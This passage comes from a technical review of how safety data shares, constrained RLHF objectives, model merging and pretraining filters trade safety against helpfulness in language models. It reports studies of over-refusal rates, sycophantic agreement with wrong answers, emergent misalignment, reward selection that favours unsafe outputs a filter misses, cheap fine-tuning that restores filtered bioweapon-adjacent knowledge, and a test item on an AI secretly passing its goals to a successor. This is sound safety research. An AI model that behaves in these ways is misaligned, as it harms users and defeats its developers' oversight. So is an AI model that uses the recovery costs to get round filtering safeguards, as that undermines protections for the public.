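DataRx compares each dataset answer with the answer the model already gives. It first averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and, separately, over 100 harmful answers. The refusal score R of any response is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. DataRx then ranks the examples by

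R(dataset's answer) − R(model's own answer).

For the insect question, the difference is −0.108 − 0.164, or about −0.27, so the example ranks near the bottom. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, which is paired with a refusal in the dataset, the difference is 0.140 − (−0.100) = 0.24, so that example ranks near the top.

Much of the improvement seems to come from leaving out answers that comply with harmful requests. DataRx considers only refusals of such requests. A simpler method that also keeps only these refusals, balanced across types of harm, lowered Llama's rate on BeaverTails to 27.89%, more than two-thirds of the way from the random sample's rate to DataRx's. That is still higher than the rate with no safety data, so compliant answers may not be the only problem with BeaverTails.

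Covering many kinds of risk helps even when all the examples are good. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing 1,200 safety prompts from the same dataset. Its method favours short prompts that together activate as many safety-related features inside a language model as possible. After fine-tuning on prompts chosen this way, 10.02% of responses to one set of jailbreak prompts were unsafe, compared with 19.68% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen prompts.

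### Share, amount and length of training

In many of these experiments, changing the share of safety data also changed how long the model trained. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined a fixed set of 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe responses with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples. The safety share fell from a half to a sixth, but the training set also tripled. With full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, more general data preserved more capability but improved safety less. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lower share from that of the extra training.

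*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a similar scan, run after an earlier version of the Portuguese-language model refused too much. Every training set contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign or sensitive requests, while the share of general data varied from 10% to 60%. The training set therefore grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. With the same number of passes over the data, the model with the most general data trained for more than twice as long as the model with the least.

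Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with 2,400 examples in every run. Some were safety examples, and the rest, which they call over-refusal data, paired harmless requests that sound harmful with helpful answers. They started from a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and averaged the results over several benchmarks.

| Training examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
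|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 safety and 1,200 over-refusal | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 over-refusal | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Swapping half of the safety examples for over-refusal examples halved over-refusal and raised unsafe responses by only 2.3 points. Swapping the other half reduced over-refusal by less than 10 points but raised unsafe responses by 23 points. The proportions therefore matter even when the length of training stays the same, as they did in the medical sweep.

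The content of the helpful examples matters too. Before their scan, Manacá's developers had a version that refused 8 of 34 harmless requests, including some about helping a friend in crisis. They increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises, and kept general data at about 48% of the mixture. The new version refused 4 of the 34. The sample is tiny, but a real improvement is plausible because the change targeted a known gap.

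### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with a LoRA add-on. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildJailbreak is a jailbreak test from a different source than the training data, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
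| Full, 4,000 safety examples | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, 4,000 safety and 12,000 general | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, 4,000 safety examples | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, the model's MMLU score fell far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the team's manual checks found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Adding general data fixed most of these problems but removed most of the safety gain. Training with LoRA on safety data alone made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning on safety data alone, with little loss of capability. On these measures, the best share of safety data could therefore be 100% with LoRA and much lower with full fine-tuning.

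Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA interferes less with existing abilities because its changes lie in directions that the original weights barely use. But LoRA didn't fully preserve capability in every model. Mistral's MMLU score fell from 56.81 to 53.36, slightly more than with full fine-tuning on the mixture. The comparison also lacks an over-refusal benchmark and a LoRA run with general data. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and Manacá's developers used it for their safety training, yet both teams still found substantial over-refusal. Even if LoRA protects capability, developers still need to balance refusals against helpful answers.

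### Small tests and familiar prompts

Manacá's developers tested each mixture on 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones. The model refused all 16 harmful requests with up to 30% general data, 15 with 40%, 14 with 50% and 15 with 60%. Even a model that refused all 16 could have a true refusal rate of about 80%, so the test is too small to rank the mixtures by safety.

The over-refusal results are more informative. The number of harmless requests refused fell from 11 with 10% general data to 3 with 40% and 2 with 50%, then rose to 4 with 60%. The fall from 11 to 2 is probably real, but the later rise is only two requests, and the developers trained only one model per mixture. They recommend 40% general data but acknowledge that the scan is exploratory. The model they released, chosen before the scan, was trained with 48.3% general data. On larger tests it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests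 and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, which supports that mixture but doesn't show that it is the best.

Detecting a difference between over-refusal rates of 5% and 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 harmless prompts per model, if the two sets of responses are independent. Li and colleagues used 500, along with 2,000 harmful prompts, in their search for a good ratio of safety data to over-refusal data. They first trained on safety data alone, where going from 600 examples to 1,800 lowered unsafe responses from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then tried 15 combinations of the two kinds of data and chose 1,200 examples of each, which gave 1.10% unsafe responses and 1.40% over-refusal.

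The grid's results were still noisy. With 1,400 safety examples, increasing the over-refusal examples from 800 to 1,000 appeared to raise over-refusal from 2.4% to 4.2%, although those examples are meant to reduce it. The chosen combination's rate of 1.40% was 7 refusals out of 500, and the lowest count in the grid was 5 refusals.

A more serious problem is that the validation prompts were too similar to the training data. The harmful prompts came from the same dataset as the safety examples. The harmless ones came from the same source as the over-refusal examples and went through the same rewriting process. On five outside benchmarks, the final model's over-refusal rate averaged 27.7%, about 20 times the rate in the search, and ranged from 10.5% to 51.9%.

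The team trained the final model with a learning rate ten times that of the search, which may explain part of the gap. However, they tuned the final settings on the same validation prompts, so those prompts probably didn't reveal a problem with the higher rate. The ratio could still be a good one, since the resulting model had a better overall balance than models trained on the alternative datasets. But the search can't show that an even split is best on unfamiliar prompts, because the team tested only three splits, including the two extremes, on the outside benchmarks with the total held fixed.

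Capability fell slightly when the team trained an existing Llama chat model on the chosen mixture. The model's MMLU score dropped from 68.43 to 66.88 and its school mathematics score from 85.67 to 83.84, but its score on a science test rose by 0.6 points.

### Protecting behaviour that the alignment data doesn't cover

A safety dataset can't cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how far a small alignment dataset protects behaviour outside the situations it covers. They built on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

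The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one context but not in others. The aim was for the model to learn this behaviour fully while staying aligned on other subjects, with the help of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Mixing these examples into the training data slightly worsened the model's alignment on other subjects. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned the medical task less well. Two other methods gave the best trade-offs. One was preference training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The other was a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the original one, measured only on the alignment prompts:

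loss on the task + β × KL divergence on the alignment prompts.

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the alignment example contains the second. Mixing that example into ordinary training pushes the second word's probability towards 1. The penalty is zero only if all three probabilities stay as they were, so each prompt ties the new model more closely to the old one than mixing does. Because the penalty can only preserve the original model's behaviour, it works only if that model already behaves well on those prompts.

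The data also contributed to the poor result for mixing. Some of the 300 answers were better than a rejected alternative but still not very good. Mixing worked better when the team used a more varied set of safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing always fails.

In the second experiment, the team trained Gemma, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. Training improved the model's mathematics, including on a related operation that was not in the data. But the model also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine, when it could give the right ones itself. To prevent this, the team used examples of an assistant correcting users about capital cities.

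Gradient projection gave the best trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. It removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the alignment loss. The KL penalty and a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations also did well, while Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, which restrict LoRA updates, did poorly. The results varied a lot across six training seeds, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. No method in either experiment removed this trade-off. Only corrections about greatest common divisors, not those about capital cities, stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors.

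In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma a rule that assigns a colour to each pair of a point on a plane and a word, with the words drawn from seven categories. They then trained it on reversed colours for words about positive emotions only, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples that used one word from another category restored the rule for that word but usually did little for other words. When the examples used five words from one category, accuracy often began to recover in other categories too. Words about negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one that changed, were the hardest to protect. Safety examples on one topic may therefore do much less than the same number spread over several topics.

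*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a better trade-off than KL penalties of this kind. The method uses LoRA add-ons to temporarily strengthen the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. The KL baseline used neutral instructions, usually 1,000, that showed neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait, so the result may not hold against a KL penalty on well-chosen alignment data.

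### Whether a good ratio can be reused

Some findings carry over between models. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in all three of their models. On both a Llama model and a Qwen model, Li and colleagues' even split gave a better overall balance than the other datasets they tested. But fine-tuning on the same 2,400 examples led to 4.4% unsafe responses and 27.7% over-refusal on Llama, and 9.7% and 15.9% on Qwen. A developer who wanted at most 5% unsafe responses could use the even split for the Llama model but would probably need more safety data for the Qwen model.

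The effect of the same safety data on the same model also depends on the rest of the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 1% of random BeaverTails examples raised Llama's attack success rate from 16.47% to 79.18% when the main task was commonsense reasoning, but left it at about 14% when the task was translation. Adding 1% of Aegis examples cut Mistral's rate from 75.59% to 16.37% when the main task was sentence completion, but only from 81.92% to 80.71% when it was coding.

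A ratio can also become outdated as a model improves. Zhang and colleagues paired the same one-sentence refusal with harmful prompts that a model already refused and with prompts it had answered unsafely. Training on the second group gave better protection on all three models. Once a model refuses those prompts too, more examples of the same kind will probably add less safety but may continue to affect over-refusal.

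A developer therefore shouldn't reuse a ratio from another dataset or model without testing it. Published results are more useful for choosing the range of a new search. That search might start with a few hundred carefully checked safety examples and a similar number of harmless requests that sound risky. Most of the work is collecting enough harmful and harmless test prompts from sources not used for the training data.

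## Weighting safety against helpfulness in the training objective

The share of safety data is an indirect way to set how much safety counts in training. A developer can also set it in the objective itself. Give each model a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, and train to maximise

(1 − λ)H + λS,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only helpfulness counts, and at λ = 1 only safety does. Raising λ never lowers the safety score of the best model, but it may lower its helpfulness.

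A model lies on the Pareto frontier if no other available model beats it on one score without doing worse on the other. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the model with the highest weighted sum is on the frontier. But some frontier models don't have the highest weighted sum for any λ.

### Weighting losses and mixing data

In supervised fine-tuning, the two scores are usually the negative losses on two datasets. Drawing each example from the safety data with probability λ then gives the same update on average as weighting the losses, as in the medical study.

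This equivalence is easy to break because refusals tend to be short and many training programs average the loss over tokens instead of examples. If safety examples have 50 tokens and the others have 200, an even split of examples gives safety only a fifth of the tokens, so the real λ is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Sampling at a low rate is also noisier. With λ = 0.01 and 64 examples per update, about half of the updates include no safety examples.

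In reinforcement training, a developer can score each response for both safety and helpfulness, which has an effect that changing the share of risky prompts can't reproduce. If only ordinary prompts are scored for helpfulness and only risky ones for safety, a model that refuses every risky prompt gets full marks for safety and loses nothing for being unhelpful, whatever the share. If every response gets both scores, training also rewards helping with the harmless part of a risky request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes such a reward. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including safe redirection. GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments gave results in the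 same direction.

### Models that no weighting selects

Suppose a developer can choose among three models, A, B and C, with (H, S) scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). All three are on the frontier. The weighted sum is 1 − λ for A, 0.4 for B and λ for C. At least one of 1 − λ and λ is always 0.5 or more, so no λ selects B. If the developer instead maximises H subject to S being at least 0.4, A is ruled out and B beats C. *SURF* (2026) lists this approach, the ε-constraint method, among the standard alternatives to a weighted sum.

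On a graph of H against S, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the frontier curves inwards there. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the general result that fixed weights can reach only the parts of the frontier that curve outwards. If the whole frontier curves inwards, *ParetoHqD* (2025) notes, fixed weights can select only its endpoints. One way to avoid this limit is to keep the scores separate during the search, as *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) does when it uses an evolutionary method to combine expert models.

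It is unclear how often such dents matter for language models. Answering half of all requests with A and half with C gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both. Language models already choose their words at random, so a single model could in principle behave like this mixture. If training could produce every such mixture, the frontier of average scores would have no dents. But training adjusts a network's parameters and may never find the mixture. A developer might also prefer B because the mixture is completely unsafe half the time.

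### Safe RLHF

A developer seldom knows the right λ in advance but may be able to say how safe the model has to be. Constrained training uses that safety level as a threshold, raising λ while measured safety is below it and lowering λ once measured safety is above it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses on helpfulness and, separately, on harm. They also labelled each response as safe or harmful. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and the labels set the cost model's zero point, so that a positive cost means a harmful response. The language model then learned to maximise reward − μ × cost. This is the weighted sum again, apart from its scale, with λ = μ/(1 + μ). During training, the multiplier changes by the rule

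ln μ ← ln μ + α·μ·(average cost − threshold),

where α sets the speed. With α = 0.04 and μ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the threshold raises μ to 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to 0.92.

The team put Alpaca-7B, a model with little safety training, through three rounds of this training. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model much more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons, so it can't have just refused everything. Each round also added newly labelled responses, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

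A comparison with seven fixed values of μ, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint itself. The extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the constrained run, as judged by GPT-4. This is a little puzzling. If training always found the best model for a given weight, a constrained run that settled at μ = 1.3 would produce the same model as a run fixed at 1.3. The advantage probably comes from how μ changed during training, or from the gaps between the values tested. Even without such an advantage, one constrained run takes less compute than seven fixed ones.

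Adjusting λ during training doesn't reach models in the dent in the frontier either. Suppose the safety threshold for the three models is 0.4. Training starts at A, which is not safe enough, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.5, the best model is C, which is safer than it needs to be, so λ falls until A is the best model again. The run meets the threshold on average if it spends 40% of its time at C, but it never reaches B, and the developer can release only one model. Real training moves more gradually, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also treats oscillation as a practical problem and proposes a more stable update with convergence guarantees.

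### Successors to Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the model misses the threshold:

H − penalty × (shortfall in S below the threshold).

With a penalty of 2, the three models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so B scores highest, as it does with any penalty above 1.5. A fixed penalty can therefore select a model that a weighted sum can't. The remaining shortfall generally shrinks in inverse proportion to the penalty, provided that training finds the best model.

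On 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, human judges found the team's model less harmful than one trained by Safe RLHF in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. These are moderate gains, and since the team also replaced the cost model, it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed. The team reports a much larger gap on 120 jailbreak prompts, with 106 safe responses against 22, but they judged safety there with the same cost model they had used to train their own model.

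A different approach allows for sampling error. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a pessimistic estimate of the average cost, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation. They then test the model on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on its average cost is above the threshold, the method returns no model. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 compared the result with a Safe RLHF model on 100 prompts. The new method won on helpfulness for 55% of prompts and lost for 30%, and won on harmlessness for 46% and lost for 29%.

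The method is meant to return an unsafe model at most 10% of the time. It never did so in 30 trials, which is only just enough to support that limit. All 30 models also passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well that test catches unsafe models.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee keeps the average cost at or below zero, but a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. The team trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-harmful labels that Dai and colleagues had used. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in training.

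*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text. This makes the balance easier to change later, but the method still relies on a learned cost.

### Meeting the constraint without being safe

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this was too hard to enforce, so they constrained the average cost instead. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +20 average −2.5, which meets a threshold of zero even though the last response is very harmful. The team used a stricter threshold of −3 in the later rounds, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, but their own penalty also applies to an average over responses.

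The cost model, which the constraint relies on, makes mistakes too. In the first round, it classified 95.62% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. Accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, when the responses came from safer models and the prompts included deliberate attacks.

Pandit and colleagues found that many of its errors were false alarms. It rated one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical". It rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 85%, so different prompts or a different way of converting the scores may explain part of the gap. The training data is one likely cause of the false alarms. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons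 can cause the less safe of two harmless responses to be rated unsafe. False alarms don't directly make a model dangerous, but they train it to avoid certain words, which doesn't reliably prevent harm.

Selecting for high reward can make a system more likely to return harmful responses that a safety check misses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this in a system that generates N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. In the paper's toy example, 39% of responses are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe but accepted, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward errors are five times as widely spread for the unsafe responses as for the safe ones. Choosing at random among the accepted responses gives an unsafe one about 2.5% of the time, while choosing the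 highest reward among 8,192 candidates gives an unsafe one 99.96% of the time.

The effect was much smaller with real models. The team generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard as the filter. A separate classifier labelled responses as safe or unsafe, but the team didn't treat its labels as ground truth. With the reward model from the first round of Safe RLHF, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. In most of these cases, a safe response was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. With a newer reward model and the same candidates, the share fell to 6.8%. More optimisation can therefore make the result safer or less safe, depending on whether the reward model gives higher rewards to the unsafe responses that the filter misses.

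Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that stays closer to random choice among accepted responses. It limits how far the unsafe share can grow but can't remove the filter's mistakes. With the newer reward model, it did worse than picking the highest reward (8.7% unsafe). These experiments involve no training, but a developer who keeps every data mixture that passes a safety benchmark and then picks the most capable one is using the same procedure, with the same weakness.

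### Training agents for safety and helpfulness in different orders

Much of this work treats safety as declining harmful requests, but an agent that uses tools can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

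Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on transcript pairs chosen for safety, helpfulness, or the average of the two. He also trained on safety and then helpfulness, and in the reverse order. He reserved half of the tasks for testing and never used the same model to score both the training data and the tests, which guards against learning one judge's quirks.

Safety training raised safety a lot, and later helpfulness training undid little of the gain. Plaut measures persistence on a scale where 0 is the safety of a model trained only on helpfulness and 1 is that of a model trained only on safety. Safety persistence averaged 0.84. In the reverse order, helpfulness persistence was only 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far training could move the model. Safety training had the stronger effect in both orders, possibly because the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this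 explanation but can't rule it out.

Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. None of the runs clearly improved both, including those that trained on the average score. But a model can score higher on both than this line implies, since some actions, such as checking the patient's records before acting, can earn full marks on both. GPT-5.1, whose transcripts were in the training data, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, well above Llama 3.1 8B's 1.39 and 2.25.

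The way Plaut built the averaged data may explain why training on it didn't help more. A total refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while a reckless completion can score 0 and 3. Both average 1.5, so neither is preferred. Plaut kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2, which left far fewer pairs than for either single objective, and extra passes over the data only partly made up for this. The study covers one benchmark and one training method, preference training with LoRA, so it doesn't rule out that small agents can learn to be both safe and helpful.

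### Setting the weights after training

A developer can also postpone the choice of weights until training is over. Merging starts from several copies of a model, each trained on different data, and combines their parameters:

merged model = base + a₁τ₁ + … + aₙτₙ,

where τᵢ is the change in the parameters from training on dataset i, and aᵢ is its weight. Changing a weight takes minutes because it requires no new training.

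*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compared merged models with models trained on mixed data in six languages, and found that merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%. Merging models that had each been trained on a single language improved safety by about 7% and general performance by about 4%. Some merging methods didn't help consistently, so a developer would have to test the method as well as the weights.

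*OPTIMER* (Song and Utiyama, 2026) searches for the merging weights automatically, using Bayesian optimisation. Song and Utiyama trained separate copies of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, each on a billion tokens of one kind of text, such as Japanese, Chinese or mathematics. They then added the changes from Google's instruction-tuned version. Searching over 100 sets of weights took 8.6 hours, compared with 128.9 hours to train on a single data mixture. Training the separate copies takes as long as training on the mixture, but only has to happen once. They also retrained on mixed data, using the merging weights as proportions. The table shows average scores on capability tests.

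| Datasets | Equal mixture | Mixture using the merging weights | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and mathematics | 67.86 | 68.70 | 69.98 |
| Japanese and code | 67.23 | 67.44 | 69.68 |
| Japanese, Chinese and mathematics | 63.71 | 68.66 | 70.37 |

Using the merging weights as data proportions worked better than using equal shares in all three cases. This recovered about three-quarters of the merged model's advantage with three datasets, but less than a tenth with Japanese and code. The weights are therefore only a rough guide to how much of each dataset to use.

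The baselines are also fairly weak. Song and Utiyama compared merging only with equal mixtures, not optimised ones. The search could adjust the weight on the instruction-tuned changes, but this weight was fixed for the mixtures. A model trained on Japanese alone, with the same fixed weight, averaged 70.19, higher than two of the three merged models.

None of these tests measures safety, though TruthfulQA comes closest, since it checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The merged models scored 52 to 55 on it, and the equal mixtures scored 38 to 50. Merging could still be useful for safety work because each trial produces a full-size model, so a developer can measure its refusals directly instead of predicting them from a small model's loss.

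Such a search would need to measure more than refusals. When Song and Utiyama chose weights for Chinese alone, the merged model scored 63.60 on a Chinese exam but 1.60 on a programming test. Weights chosen for Japanese gave 62.85 and 69.20 on the same two tests. Compared with the Japanese weights, the Chinese weights gained less than a point on the Chinese exam and lost almost all programming ability, which the search didn't measure.

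## Experiments that change what a model reads in pretraining

Fine-tuning and merging start from a model that has already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, but some researchers change the pretraining text itself. They may want to stop a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more infectious, or to influence how it behaves, such as whether it deceives people. A set of questions can show whether a model lacks the knowledge, but deception is much harder to test because it shows up only in what the model does. The experiments on both compare a few hand-picked datasets and don't use the regression methods for setting pretraining proportions.

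### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the midtraining data. A milder version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them in the data. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

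The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to bioweapons research. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and were no better than chance on the version with separate answers. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense, or school and college biology. But the team left virology out of those checks because it overlaps with the dangerous material, so the checks wouldn't detect a loss of legitimate virology knowledge.

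*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from work at Anthropic. Filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. On a four-way test, where chance is 25%, that would be a fall from 40% to 35%, for example.

### What a low score leaves out

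A developer can't tell from a test at release how long the ignorance will last. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, so a developer choosing by those scores would have picked it. But ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text soon brought the knowledge back in the circuit-broken models and not in the filtered ones. The circuit-broken models had probably kept the knowledge and only stopped producing it in their answers.

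Filtering also held up better when the team tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how good the text would have to be, so it's hard to say how much protection the difficulty of obtaining it gives.

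A filtered model can also use information that it never learned. The team produced 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on them when the abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The score without the abstract may be a fair measure of what the model remembers, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do with a search tool. (Someone with a search tool could also find the text without the model, so the model may add little in that case.)

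A score can also rise without any gain in knowledge. In another experiment, the team added documents containing false biology to the midtraining data, hoping to make the filtered models even less capable, but the models' scores often went up. False statements can't have taught the models the right answers, and the team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions. This is a reason to be careful with small differences on WMDP-Bio in either direction.

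### Filtering viral proteins

Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the training entries, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%.

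The filters raised the loss on viral proteins but changed the loss on non-viral proteins by less than 0.01 at every model size. Broader filters did more damage to viral predictions, but with diminishing returns. In the model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the damage by a factor of only 1.6.

The effect also grew with model size. The team computed the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered this correlation by 0.124 in the largest model and by 0.068 in the next largest, with no significant change in the smaller ones. The gap grew because going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on non-viral proteins. A developer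 who tested the filter only on small models would have concluded that it did not affect mutation prediction.

The average hides large differences between viral families. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best, accounted for about 77% of the total increase in the largest model's viral loss. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. A low average score could therefore be falsely reassuring about the other families.

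Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing, at $4 per processor-hour. The figure excludes the cost of finding suitable data, an omission Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. The two studies agree about the facts more than their tone suggests. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with weaker safeguards, whereas Maiwald and colleagues compare the cost of reversing it with what an attacker could afford.

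Recovery cost more for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones, but their numbers only weakly support this. At their prices, recovery cost about $14 for the model with 650 million parameters. The largest model needs 4.1 times as much compute per token, so recovery with the same amount of data would cost about $57, which is within the range measured for that model. It may therefore have needed no more data than the smaller model. If cost rose in proportion to model size, reversing the filter in a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a casual user but not a determined group.

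The team trained only one model for each size and filter. They stress that all three tests measure capability on viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet connects these scores with the ability to cause harm.

### Adding and removing text about AI

The web contains much fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive or attack people. A model trained on such text may learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the data, and repeated some of the remaining documents to replace them. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems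 in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included ordinary safety data. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action, in percent. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

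| Pretraining text | Before post-training, covered questions | Before, other questions | After post-training, covered questions | After, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
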